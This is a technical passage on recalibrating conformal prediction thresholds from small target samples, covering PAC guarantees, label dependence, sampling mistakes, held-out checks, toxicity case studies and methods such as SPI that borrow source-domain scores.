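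Users can get smaller prediction sets by lowering either the minimum coverage or the confidence. With 100 labels, a minimum of 90% at 95% confidence requires a threshold at rank 96. Lowering the confidence to 90% allows rank 95, for an expected coverage of 94.1%. Lowering the minimum to 85% and keeping 95% confidence allows rank 92, for an expected coverage of 91.1%. This last threshold is only one rank above the ordinary one, and it lets the user state a minimum coverage.

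The same tradeoff applies with fewer labels than the PAC minimums. If the threshold is the largest of n scores, one can guarantee coverage of δ^(1/n) with confidence 1 − δ. At 90% confidence, that is 79% coverage with 10 labels and 86% with 15.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse, to find the coverage that an ordinary predictor exceeds with a given confidence. The last column of the table for 9 to 99 labels is an example. The paper's central equation contains an error. It sets the probability that coverage falls below the minimum equal to the confidence level, such as 95%, but by the paper's own definition of the guarantee, that probability should be one minus the confidence level, or 5% in this case.

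### Fixing the rank before seeing the scores

Both guarantees assume that the user fixes α and δ, and hence the rank, before looking at the calibration scores. A user would violate this assumption by, for example, sorting 100 scores, noticing a large gap above the 95th, and setting the threshold at the 95th because the next score up would make the prediction sets much larger.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) examines this mistake in control engineering, where researchers use conformal prediction to bound the states a system can reach. An earlier paper in that field defined the error rate using the number of calibration cases that fell outside a region. That number is random, so the guarantee for a fixed error rate does not apply.

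They make the guarantee hold for every possible count at once. With n calibration cases there are n + 1 possible counts, and each gets an equal share, δ/(n + 1), of the allowed failure probability δ. In the example with 100 scores, a user who had chosen the 95th score in advance could be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 10.2%. If the user chose it after looking at the scores, the corrected bound rises to 16.4%. The correction is conservative because it allows for any choice the user might have made.

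The problem does not arise when the user tests a label-free threshold by counting misses, because the labels are not used to choose the threshold. The count then gives a valid bound on the miss rate without correction. Dietrich and colleagues call this the holdout method.

### When the cases come from different distributions

The Beta distribution for coverage applies when the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from one distribution. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) work out how it changes when that assumption fails. They treat a change in the future cases separately from dependence among the calibration cases, because the two affect coverage differently.

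When the distribution of future cases changes, the calibration scores are still independent draws, so the share B of their own distribution that the threshold covers still follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k). The coverage of future cases is h(B), where h converts coverage under the calibration distribution into coverage under the new one. The "transport" in the title refers to this conversion.

In the running example, h(B) = B/1.2. With 99 source labels, coverage in the target domain has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 999, the mean is unchanged and the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points, so adding source labels reduces the variation in coverage without correcting its mean.

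The same calculation applies to target labels that have gone out of date. For a regression model with normally distributed errors, Ramos and colleagues find that if errors grow by 10% after calibration, a nominal 90% coverage drops by about three points, which is as large as the standard deviation of coverage with 99 labels. With that many labels, a modest drift in the target domain can therefore matter as much as random variation in which labels are sampled, and with 1,000 labels it would matter far more than that variation.

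### Labels that repeat one another

Dependence among the calibration labels changes the Beta distribution of coverage. Ramos and colleagues analyze a simple case in which b independent units, such as patients, each contribute m identical scores. There are n = bm labels, but the k-th smallest score is the ⌈k/m⌉-th smallest of b independent scores, so coverage follows the Beta distribution for b units rather than n.

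Suppose a hospital labels 100 tissue images, ten from each of ten patients, and each patient's images are so alike that they have the same score. The ordinary rule for 100 labels picks the 91st smallest score, which is the largest of the ten patients' scores. Expected coverage for a new patient is 10/11, or about 91%, but the chance that coverage is below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 100 independent labels, that chance would be 0.2%.

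Having fewer patients can also break the marginal guarantee. Suppose the 100 images come from five patients, with 20 images each, and all images from a patient have the same score. The 91st smallest score is then the largest of the five patients' scores, and expected coverage for a new patient is 5/6, or 83%. The 100 images are not exchangeable with an image from a new patient, because they are grouped by patient and the new image belongs to none of the groups. Five patients are too few for any finite threshold to guarantee 90% coverage, but the formula still gives one when applied to 100 images.

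Real images from one patient are similar but not identical, so the effective number of labels lies between the number of patients and the number of images. A cautious user can take one image per patient and use the number of patients as the number of labels in all the tables above. With a budget of 30 labels, labeling one image from each of 30 patients is better than labeling ten images from each of three.

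Labels collected in sequence, such as readings from one engine, raise a similar problem. Ramos and colleagues simulate 50 calibration scores, each partly dependent on the one before, and measure coverage of later cases. For the next case, stronger dependence makes coverage more variable and very low coverage more likely. Twenty-five steps later, the link between the last calibration score and the test case has mostly faded. But the calibration scores still carry partly overlapping information, so if the dependence is strong, coverage remains more variable than it would be with 50 independent labels.

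Ramos and colleagues also prove that, in general, expected coverage differs from k/(n + 1) by at most the distance that the distribution of coverage has moved, on average, from the Beta distribution. The corresponding bound on the chance of a bad calibration set is much weaker and can exceed 100% when this distance is large. Users would also need to know the distance, and they leave estimating it from data to future work. For someone with a few dozen labels, the practical safeguard is to collect them independently, from as many separate patients, machines or days as possible, and close to when the predictor will be used.

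## Setting and checking a threshold from the target sample alone

The label counts given so far assume that the labeled cases are a random sample of the cases the predictor will be used on. If they are, the arithmetic is quick. Collecting the sample takes most of the work in recalibration and is where most of the mistakes happen.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the model and the nonconformity score. Neither may change in response to the calibration labels. (Some target labels can go into retraining the model, but then other cases have to supply the threshold.)
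2. Fix α and the kind of guarantee, marginal or PAC, along with δ for the PAC version. Together with the planned number of labels, these choices determine the rank.
3. Draw the cases at random from the stream that the predictor will serve. A hospital could list every scan from the past month and let a random number generator pick 20.
4. Label every case drawn, including the ones that are slow or unpleasant to label.
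5. Compute the score of each true answer, sort the scores, and read off the threshold at the chosen rank.
6. Report the threshold with its guarantee, the number of labels, and the place and period they came from.

The third step justifies the guarantee. Wieczorek (2023), in *Design-based conformal prediction*, explains why in terms of survey sampling, where the population is a finite list and the only randomness comes from how the analyst samples from it. If the calibration cases are a simple random sample from the list and the test case is another random draw from it, the cases are exchangeable for any population, so the user needs to know how they were drawn but not how their scores are distributed. Strictly, the guarantee covers only scans on last month's list. Extending it to next month's scans assumes that the stream of scans stays the same.

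### A worked example with 20 labels

Suppose the user in the running example, where target scores are uniform between 0 and 1.2, draws and labels 20 cases. The sorted scores are

0.04, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.44, 0.53, 0.58, 0.66, 0.69, 0.75, 0.80, 0.87, 0.91, 0.96, 1.01, 1.05, 1.16.

The old source threshold of 0.90 would have missed five of the 20 labeled target cases. For a marginal guarantee of 90%, the rank is ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19, so the new threshold is the 19th smallest score, 1.05. Expected coverage at that rank is 19/21, or 90.5%. This particular threshold covers 1.05/1.2 = 87.5% of target cases, though the user can't know this. Such a shortfall isn't unusual, since coverage falls below 90% in 39% of samples with 20 labels.

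With 20 labels, a user who asked for the PAC guarantee with δ = 0.10 would get an infinite threshold, because that guarantee requires at least 22 labels. The predictor would then return every possible answer unless the user found two more labels.

| Threshold | Score | Expected coverage | Coverage reached with 90% confidence | Actual coverage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th smallest | 1.01 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 84.2% |
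| 19th smallest | 1.05 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 20th smallest | 1.16 | 95.2% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| None (every answer) | ∞ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A report on the 19th score should include both middle columns: 90% coverage on average over samples, and at least 82% coverage for this particular threshold with 90% confidence. If 82% is too low, the largest score is nearly as good as the unavailable PAC threshold, but the user should decide whether to use it before seeing the scores.

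### Coarse steps and two ways to smooth them

With 20 labels, moving the threshold by one rank changes expected coverage by 1/21, or 4.8 points, and nothing in between is available. Because the formula rounds up to the next rank, expected coverage can be well above the target. With 19 labels and a 90% target, the threshold is the 18th smallest score and expected coverage is exactly 90%. With 18 labels, the rank is still 18, which is now the largest score, so expected coverage rises to 94.7% and the prediction sets get larger.

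Randomizing the rank removes the excess coverage. With 18 labels, the 17th score gives expected coverage of 17/19 and the 18th gives 18/19, so using the 17th nine times in ten and the 18th one time in ten gives exactly 90% on average. The same method is formally valid with only eight labels, where the ordinary threshold is infinite, if it uses the largest score nine times in ten and returns every possible answer the other time. Few people would want this in a clinic, because two patients with identical scans could get different sets by chance. Randomization also does nothing about the variation between calibration samples, which is the bigger problem.

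A more common practice randomizes the score instead. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this for classifiers whose score adds up the probabilities of all classes at least as likely as the true one. The randomized score includes only a random fraction of the true class's probability, which tends to bring coverage closer to the target with smaller sets. This breaks up ties and clusters in the scores, but with 20 labels a new score can still have only 21 possible ranks.

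A user could interpolate by placing the threshold nine-tenths of the way from the 18th score to the 19th, at 1.046, because (n + 1)(1 − α) is 18.9. For uniform scores, this gives exactly 90% expected coverage. For other distributions, the finite-sample guarantee is only 85.7%, which follows from the threshold being at least the 18th score. Expected coverage can come close to that figure when scores bunch very tightly toward a maximum, since hardly any cases then fall between the 18th score and the threshold.

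Interpolation can also happen by accident. For the 90th percentile of these 20 scores, the default quantile function in common statistical software returns 1.014, a tenth of the way from the 18th score to the 19th. Over repeated samples from the running example, that rule would cover 86.2% on average. The Beta distribution of coverage does not apply to it either, because the conformal results assume order statistics, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues point out that the properties of coverage depend heavily on how the quantile is estimated. It is safer to sort the scores and pick the rank by hand.

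### Borrowing resolution from reference scores

Random Score Alignment, described in *RSA-CP* (Bhagwat, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fills the gaps between m real calibration scores with N reference scores. The reference scores may come from a simulator, a fitted model, an earlier study or even a random number generator. The method needs only these scores, not complete synthetic cases.

The method first puts the real and reference scores on the same scale, because the reference scores may be shifted or stretched relative to the real ones. It does this by applying an increasing function to the real scores that maps their distribution onto that of the reference scores. This is optimal transport, which in one dimension amounts to matching quantiles. The method then forms a combined list of m + N + 1 scores, including one place for the test case, and calculates which ranks the real scores could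 plausibly occupy in it. It uses this window of ranks to correct the threshold before forming the prediction set.

There are two guarantees, both for marginal coverage. One is that coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

1/(m + N + 1) + ε,

where ε is the total variation distance between the reference and real score distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of values. With 20 real scores and 979 reference scores, the first term is a tenth of a point, compared with steps of 4.8 points for the real scores alone. The second term can swamp it. In the running example, taking source scores as the reference without any alignment gives ε = 1/6, so coverage could be almost 17 points off. Dividing the target scores by 1.2 would align them perfectly and bring ε to zero.

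The other guarantee gives lower and upper bounds on coverage that hold for any reference scores. As a simplified case, suppose a rule lets the reference scores move the threshold only within the range from the 18th to the 20th real score. Expected coverage then lies between 18/21 and 20/21, however misleading the reference scores are. An increasing function doesn't affect this argument, because it keeps the real scores in the same order.

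On ImageNet photographs, Bhagwat and colleagues found that the aligned version kept coverage close to the target and gave smaller prediction sets than ordinary split conformal prediction. In simulations, coverage stayed within the theoretical bounds when the alignment was imperfect. The abstract of *RSA-CP* reports consistently shorter prediction intervals, but its lay summary says the sets are smaller when the distribution of the reference scores is close to that of the real scores.

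With few labels, it is hard to tell whether that condition holds. The threshold depends on the top tenth of the score distribution, where a sample of 20 has about two real scores, too few to confirm that the reference scores have the correct upper tail. A cautious user should therefore report the bound that holds for any reference scores and treat the finer one as unconfirmed.

### How a calibration sample goes wrong

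Labeled samples are usually unrepresentative because they were chosen for convenience. A hospital may already have 20 labeled scans in a teaching archive, and teaching archives favor clear examples. If their scores happened to resemble the source scores, recalibration would leave the threshold near 0.9 and coverage at the 75% that prompted it. The user can partly check for this with unlabeled data, by comparing the archive with a month of ordinary scans on scanner type, patient age and the model's confidence. A clear difference means the archive doesn't represent ordinary scans. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the archive could still differ in how the labels relate to the images.

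Unequal sampling can be corrected with weights if it is deliberate and recorded. Suppose night scans make up 10% of the stream, and the user draws each night scan with nine times the probability of a day scan so that half the sample comes from the night. Each night case then gets a weight of 0.2 and each day case a weight of 1.8 in the weighted threshold that Tibshirani and colleagues devised for covariate shift. These weights are known exactly, so the user doesn't have to estimate a density ratio. However, by the usual survey approximation, 20 labels weighted this way are only about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. Wieczorek shows how to use such weights for surveys and observes that several conformal papers analyzing a large US medical survey appear to have ignored its sampling design.

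Dropping the cases that are hard to label does more damage, because experts and models often struggle with the same cases. If the experts set aside the 10% of target cases with the highest scores, the remaining scores in the running example range from 0 to 1.08, and a threshold that covers 90% of them covers only 81% of all cases. In general, dropping the fraction d of cases with the highest scores multiplies coverage by 1 − d.

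The user should record both the number of cases drawn and the number labeled, because a gap between them shows that labels are missing. The user can then give each unlabeled case an infinite score and compute the rank from the number drawn. If the user draws 40 cases and cannot label two of them, the rank for 90% coverage is ⌈41 × 0.9⌉ = 37, and the threshold is the 37th smallest of the 38 known scores. Ignoring the two unlabeled cases would give the 36th. The coverage guarantee still holds because the infinite scores cannot lower the threshold below what the true scores would give. With 20 cases drawn, a second missing label makes the threshold infinite.

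Including several cases from the same patient makes a calibration sample effectively smaller, and it can also make the check on the threshold misleading. In the earlier example, all images from a given patient have the same score, and the sample covers ten patients. Suppose the user checks the threshold on ten more images from each of these patients. The threshold is the highest of the ten patients' scores, so the check always shows 100% coverage, although expected coverage for a new patient is only 91%.

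Ahmed (2026), in *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting*, warns that random splits of records may also put the same season, home or device on both sides of the split. His protocol assigns whole patients to either target calibration or a sealed test set, and does not use the test labels for training, tuning or setting the threshold. Ahmed tried it only on semi-synthetic data, but the rule is easy to adopt.

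Choosing after seeing the results is harder to spot, since the final report may look the same as an honest one. Dietrich and colleagues dealt with a rank chosen this way. The same problem arises when a user tries several nonconformity scores on the 20 labels and keeps the one with the smallest sets. If the scores are equally good, the one with the smallest sets is the one whose threshold was too low by chance. With a single score and 20 labels, coverage falls below 80% in 7% of samples. With the best-looking of five equally good scores whose errors were independent, it would fall below 80% in 30%. Scores computed on the same cases are correlated, so the real figure will be lower than 30%, but still above 7%.

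The simplest protection is to choose the score on source data. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) offers another, a rank-based recalibration that restores the 1 − α guarantee after the user has selected among split conformal predictors. Users of this method can't select by comparing set sizes computed from the ordinary thresholds, because those thresholds already depend on the whole calibration set. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) addresses the case where users want to trade coverage for precision after seeing the data. Without such a correction, a reader can't rule out selection unless someone recorded α and the score before the labels arrived.

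Even a perfect calibration sample goes out of date when the target distribution changes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the resulting loss of coverage by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two distribution functions. The coverage of a threshold q is F(q), where F is the distribution function of the scores, so if F has moved by at most 5 percentage points anywhere since calibration, coverage has fallen by at most 5 points. For the shift from source to target in the running example, the distance is 16.7 points and the loss at 0.9 is 15 points, so the bound can be fairly tight.

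Measuring the distance between the calibration scores and later scores also requires labels. With 50 scores in each sample, the gap between the two has to reach 28 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. A rise in average prediction set size on incoming cases is a warning sign that needs no labels, but it misses changes in the correct answers for familiar-looking inputs.

### Replacing only the calibration set in toxicity prediction

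Toxicology provides an unusually direct test of recalibration because laboratories keep measuring new compounds that differ chemically from the old ones, and they cannot always retrain their models because the original data may be private. Morger, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*, used Tox21, a public collection of roughly 10,000 chemicals tested on 12 biological endpoints and released in three parts. They used the first part, with about 7,600 compounds per endpoint, for training and the original calibration sets, and the last part, with about 550, as the target. The nominal coverage was 80%.

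A follow-up by Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues (2022), *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance*, covered 12 endpoints from the ChEMBL database, split by publication date, and two endpoints where the models were trained on public data and tested on compounds measured in-house at the chemical company BASF. Both studies changed only the calibration set, not the trained models. The table gives the share of single-label sets because only those are informative in a two-class problem.

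| Target compounds | New calibration set | Coverage before → after | Single-label sets before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21, final release | about 254 from the middle release | 69% → 79% | 72% → 51% |
| Tox21, final release | random half of the final release | 69% → 82% | 72% → 50% |
| ChEMBL, most recent | about 500, older | 56% → 73% | 83% → 79% |
| ChEMBL, most recent | about 500, newer | 56% → 76% | 83% → 74% |
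| ChEMBL, most recent | both, about 1,000 | 56% → 77% | 83% → 73% |
| BASF, liver toxicity | 90 earlier BASF compounds | 47% → 82% | 89% → 38% |
| BASF, chromosome damage | earlier BASF compounds | 50% → 74% | 94% → 40% |

(The ChEMBL and BASF figures are averages of the two classes' results.)

The 82% coverage in the second row is the least surprising result, because random halves of one set are exchangeable by construction. The other rows are closer to real use, since their calibration compounds came from a different release or an earlier period than the target. Recalibration helped in all of them, but on ChEMBL it left coverage 3 to 7 points below 80%. Chance can't explain an average shortfall that large over 12 endpoints with 500 calibration compounds each, so the likely cause is drift between the calibration compounds and the later ones. Doubling the calibration set hardly helped, which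 fits that explanation.

The choice of calibration compounds mattered more than their number. For the estrogen receptor endpoint, the newer calibration set worked clearly better than the older one. Morger and colleagues measured how similar each target compound was to its nearest neighbor in each calibration set and in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.42 for the newer set, 0.33 for the training data, and 0.29 for the older set. This comparison needs no toxicity labels, so a user could make it before deciding which compounds to test.

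Coverage rose almost entirely because the recalibrated predictor returned both labels more often. On the BASF liver data, the original predictor usually gave a single label and covered only 20% of toxic compounds. After recalibration it covered 80% of them, but it returned both labels for most compounds. For chromosome damage, coverage of the harmful class rose from 0% to 88%, while coverage of the harmless class fell from 99% to 61%. The harmful class was well represented among the new calibration compounds, and the harmless calibration compounds apparently resembled the later compounds less.

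Adding the 254 Tox21 compounds to the training data and refitting gave 77% coverage and kept single-label sets at 71%. The new compounds made up about 3% of the enlarged training data, which may be why coverage changed less than it did when they replaced the calibration set.

These studies calibrated each class separately, so some thresholds were set from only a few compounds. For one Tox21 endpoint, the middle release contained three active compounds. With three scores, the plain rank formula sets the threshold for 80% coverage at the fourth smallest score, which does not exist, so every prediction set has to include "active". Test sets can also be small. The final BASF liver compounds included 15 toxic ones, and covering 12 of them is compatible with true coverage anywhere from 52% to 96%.

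### Checking a threshold on held-out labels

A user may want to test the new threshold before relying on it. Suppose the prediction sets cover 42 of 50 further cases that were drawn at random and not used for calibration. Measured coverage is 84%, which appears too low.

With 42 of 50 cases covered, the exact 95% binomial interval for coverage is 70.9% to 92.8%. Its lower end is the coverage at which 42 or more covered cases would have probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the coverage at which 42 or fewer would. The interval contains both 75% and 90%, so 50 cases are too few to rule out either value, and the threshold may be fine. If coverage were exactly 90%, 42 or fewer covered cases would occur 12% of the time.

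Fifty cases would contradict 90% only if the sets missed ten or more. A threshold with true coverage of 85% produces that many misses about 21% of the time, so the check would usually pass it. The number of labels needed to do better follows from a standard calculation. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%,

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.

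The exact test needs slightly more labels, around 270, because misses come in whole numbers. Detecting a drop to 80% takes about 70 labels by the same formula.

With a few dozen labels, holding some back for a check is often a poor use of them. If there are 70 labels, calibrating on 20 and checking on 50 could produce a rough threshold and an inconclusive test. Calibrating on all 70 allows a PAC threshold at the 67th smallest score, which gives 90% confidence of at least 90% coverage and is more informative than the 50-case check would be.

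The guarantee assumes that the labeled sample is random, so it can't be used to test that assumption. A held-out set can help, but only if it doesn't share the sample's faults. If the experts dropped the hard cases before the user split the labels, the held-out set will lack them too, and the check will pass anyway. A much better check uses cases drawn from the live stream after deployment, all of them labeled. This also detects drift.

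### The beta-binomial law and the risk of a single draw

Measured coverage varies for two reasons: the calibration sample decides the true coverage of the threshold, and the check sample decides how accurately the user sees it. Hulsman combines the two. Given true coverage C, the number of covered cases among M independent checks is binomial with success probability C. Since C itself follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k) when scores have no ties, the count follows a beta-binomial distribution. Its mean is Mk/(n + 1), and the variance of measured coverage is

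k(n + 1 − k)(n + 1 + M) / (M(n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With 20 calibration labels, a threshold at rank 19 and 50 checked cases, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is 7.5 percentage points. About 70% of the variance comes from the calibration sample, so even unlimited checks would reduce the standard deviation only to 6.3 points.

A user can therefore check the 42 covered cases in two ways, using the binomial interval to judge whether this threshold covers 90% and the beta-binomial distribution to judge whether something went wrong in the sampling. The second check needs a different distribution because a correct procedure sometimes yields a poor threshold. With 20 calibration labels and no mistakes, 42 or fewer of the 50 cases are covered 20% of the time. Ten misses would be reason enough to replace the threshold, but only 13 or more would be surprising, at the 5% level, for a correctly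 run recalibration.

Most published evaluations average out this variation. They draw a small calibration set, measure coverage, repeat the process 100 times and report the mean. Hulsman shows that averaging R independent draws divides the variance by R, so in this example the reported mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points around 90.5%. The method would appear to hit its target almost exactly, but a user gets only one draw, and about seven in 100 draws have true coverage below 80%.

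When all the draws are random splits of one labeled pool, as they usually are, their average coverage is fixed in advance. Suppose 70 cases with distinct scores are repeatedly split into 20 for calibration and 50 for checking. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are exchangeable, so measured coverage averaged over all possible splits is exactly 19/21, even if the cases come from the wrong hospital. The spread across splits also follows the beta-binomial law whatever the cases are. Such an experiment can catch a programming error, and its spread gives a fair picture of how much single draws vary, but evidence about coverage in use has to come from cases outside the pool, like the later compounds in the toxicity studies.

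## Adding source calibration data to the target sample

A threshold computed from twenty target labels is right on average but can be well off in any one sample. The original calibration usually leaves far more labels from the source domain, often thousands. A user might add the source scores to the target scores in the hope of a steadier threshold, even though they come from the wrong distribution.

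### Why plain pooling fails

Suppose the user in the running example merges 1,000 source scores with the 20 target scores and applies the ordinary conformal formula to all 1,020. Source scores make up 98% of the list, so the threshold is about 0.903, barely above the old source threshold of 0.9. It covers 75% of target cases, almost the same as without the new labels.

The user could instead weight each target score 50 times as heavily as each source score, so that the two samples have equal total weight. Sampling noise aside, the threshold then rises to 0.98 and covers 82% of target cases, still eight points short of 90%.

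A short calculation explains both results. As before, let F be the distribution function of the target scores. Let G be the distribution function of the source scores, and let v be the source's share of the total weight. In large samples, the pooled threshold q satisfies

v·G(q) + (1 − v)·F(q) = 1 − α.

The target coverage of q is F(q), so rearranging gives

F(q) = 1 − α − v·(G(q) − F(q)).

Coverage therefore falls by at most v times the largest gap between the two distribution functions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), which is 16.7 percentage points in the running example.

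| Source share of the weight | Threshold | Target coverage | Lower bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (plain pooling) | 0.90 | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 0.98 | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| 12% | 1.06 | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| 0% | 1.08 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

To be sure of losing no more than 2 points, the user has to keep the source share at or below 12%. At 12%, the 1,000 source scores together weigh about as much as three target scores and reduce the sampling noise by only about an eighth. Collecting more source data makes plain pooling worse, because it pushes the source share closer to 100%.

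If the two distributions were identical, pooling would do no harm and would give a very stable threshold. The user can't tell from 20 labels whether they are. With 20 scores in one sample and 1,000 in the other, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions has to reach about 30 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, nearly twice the gap in the running example.

### A finite-sample bound on the loss

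The calculation above assumes large samples. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound for samples of any size, with no assumption about how the cases depend on one another. Each calibration case i gets a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the test case gets a weight of 1 and an infinite score. The threshold is the weighted quantile at level 1 − α. Coverage then falls short of 1 − α by at most

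Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when case i and the test case trade places. The measure is total variation distance. For a target case drawn from the same distribution as the test case, dᵢ is zero. For an independent source case, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the source and target distributions.

In the running example, dᵢ is exactly one sixth for every source case, so plain pooling can lose up to 16.3 points of coverage. With equal total weights, this bound falls to 8.1 points, which guarantees coverage of at least 81.9%. Actual coverage is about 84%, because the infinite score raises the threshold slightly.

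Unlike density-ratio weights, these weights are chosen by the user in advance, without looking at the inputs. Barber and colleagues were thinking of gradual drift, where older cases can receive steadily smaller weights. They tested the weights on Australian electricity use, where the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of the weighted intervals stayed close to it. If the data are in fact exchangeable, the weights do not reduce coverage.

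The bound depends on dᵢ, which a user with a few dozen labels doesn't know and can't estimate well. They can use the bound to understand how pooling fails, but not to work out how much coverage they have.

### How target scores can limit the damage

Equal weighting limits how far the source scores can lower the threshold. Even if every source score were tiny, the source would supply only half of the total weight, so the threshold would still have to cover 80% of the target scores to reach 90% overall. Under plain pooling, the source scores could by themselves put the threshold below every target score. But if every source score were huge, the threshold under equal weighting would be one of them, and the prediction sets could be uselessly large.

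A guardrail is a lower bound on coverage that holds however poor the borrowed data are. The simplest way to get one is to confine the threshold to a range set by the target scores. A threshold fixed at the k-th smallest of n untied target scores covers k/(n + 1) of cases on average. If a rule uses the source data in any way it likes but always keeps its threshold between the a-th and the b-th smallest target scores, then

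a/(n + 1) ≤ coverage ≤ b/(n + 1).

For the range used earlier with reference scores, from the 18th to the 20th of 20, the bounds are 85.7% and 95.2%. They hold even if someone chose the source data maliciously. Two recent methods use this approach and differ mainly in how they set the range.

### Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) introduce SPI in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*. They call the borrowed data "synthetic", but these can be real data from another population or the output of a generative model. Suppose there are n target scores and N source scores, with N much larger than n.

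1. For each rank r from 1 to n + 1, compute a window of ranks in the sorted source scores. If the target and source distributions were the same, the r-th smallest of the n + 1 target scores (test case included) would fall at a random position among the source scores, and simple counting gives the probability of each position. The window leaves out a probability of at most β/2 at each end.
2. Take a candidate answer, find its score's rank among the target scores, and map the score to a source score in the window for that rank. A score inside the window goes to the nearest source score that is not above it. A score outside the window goes to the closer end. This mapping is the "score transporter".
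3. Include the answer if its mapped score is no higher than the ordinary conformal threshold computed from the source scores.

Doing this separately for every candidate answer would be slow, but it reduces to a single threshold:

threshold = max{ min{q, S₍b₎}, S₍a₎ }.

Here S₍a₎ and S₍b₎ are the a-th and b-th smallest target scores, and q is the source threshold. (Strictly, q is the next source score above the threshold, but the difference hardly matters when N is large.) The rank a is the largest whose window lies entirely at or below the source threshold, and b is the largest whose window starts at or below it. SPI therefore uses the source threshold when it lies between S₍a₎ and S₍b₎ and otherwise moves it to the nearer of the two.

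For large N, a is the largest rank r for which P(Bin(n + 1, 1 − α) ≥ r) is at least 1 − β/2, and b is the largest r for which it exceeds β/2. With 20 labels, a 90% target and β = 0.4, the value used in the SPI experiments, this probability is 85% for r = 18, 65% for 19, 36% for 20 and 11% for 21. The thresholds are 80% for a and 20% for b, so a is 18 and b is 20.

In the earlier worked example, the 18th and 20th target scores were 1.01 and 1.16. The source threshold of 0.90 is below both, so SPI raises it to 1.01. If the source threshold had been 1.08, SPI would have used it unchanged.

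### What SPI gains and what it risks

The table compares SPI with the ordinary threshold from 20 target labels, assuming a very large source sample. In the middle column, the source and target scores have the same distribution. The last column uses the mismatched source from the running example.

| | Target labels only | SPI, matching source | SPI, running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% |
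| Standard deviation of coverage | 6.3 points | 3.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Chance of coverage below 80% | 7% | 1% | 21% |

A good source halves the spread of coverage and nearly eliminates very low coverage. A poor source leaves the user worse off than with the target labels alone, but the guardrail limits the loss, so the user is still much better off than with plain pooling, which covers 75%.

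Bashari and colleagues prove two theorems about SPI. One applies when the score distributions are close and puts coverage between

1 − α − β − ε and 1 − α + β + ε + 1/(N + 1),

where ε is the average total variation distance between the corresponding order statistics of n + 1 draws from each distribution. This is a weak promise at β = 0.4. Even for identical distributions, it guarantees only 50% coverage when the target is 90%. The proof allows for the possibility that scores outside their windows all do as much harm as they can, which is very unlikely when the distributions are close.

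The other theorem, the guardrail, guarantees that a/(n + 1) ≤ coverage ≤ b/(n + 1). It requires the target cases to be exchangeable with the test case and the source scores to have no ties, which adding a little random noise can ensure. The source data can otherwise be arbitrary and may even depend on the target labels. The user can therefore stretch the source scores to fit the target scores, or keep only the source subgroups that look most similar to the target, without setting any labels aside, as long as the number of source cases kept is fixed in advance.

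The user can also choose β to get a particular guardrail. In the example, raising β to 0.72 moves the lower end of the range from the 18th score to the 19th, so average coverage is at least 90.5% for any source. But the ordinary threshold is also the 19th score, so the source data can only make the sets larger. Borrowing can shrink the sets only if the user accepts a guardrail below the coverage of the ordinary threshold.

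The guardrail guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples. When a poor source pushes the threshold down to the 18th smallest of 20 target scores, the user can be 90% confident only that coverage is at least 75.5%. A user who needs a guarantee for a single calibration set can use the PAC rule to choose the lower end of the range. For example, with 50 labels, a threshold that never goes below the 45th smallest target score covers at least 80% of cases with 95% confidence, whatever the source data are.

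### SPI with images from other classes

The most relevant SPI experiment uses real photographs as source data instead of generated ones. Bashari and colleagues took 30 ImageNet classes as the target, with 15 labeled images in each, and set a separate threshold for each class. The source was 1,500 labeled images from 100 other classes. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. The table shows results averaged over the 30 classes.

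| | Target labels only | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **90% target:** average coverage | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| Lowest and highest class | 93.2% to 95.3% | 80.5% to 93.5% |
| Typical standard deviation of coverage | 5.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Labels per set | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| **98% target:** average coverage | 100% | 99.0% |
| Lowest and highest class | 100% | 93.6% to 100% |
| Labels per set | 30 | 6.6 |

At the 90% target, SPI made the prediction sets about a third smaller, partly because its coverage was lower. With 15 labels, the ordinary rule has to use the largest score as its threshold, which gives average coverage of 15/16, or 93.75%, above the target. A user could also get smaller sets without any source data by using the 14th-smallest score and accepting average coverage of 87.5%.

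The spread of coverage hardly changed on average, because decreases in some classes offset increases in others. For beavers, where the source threshold happened to suit the target, the standard deviation of coverage fell from about 6 points to 4, and coverage was 90.4%. For jays, the source threshold was much too low, so SPI used the 13th of the 15 scores. Coverage fell to 80.5%, close to the guardrail of 13/16, and its standard deviation rose from about 7 points to 10.

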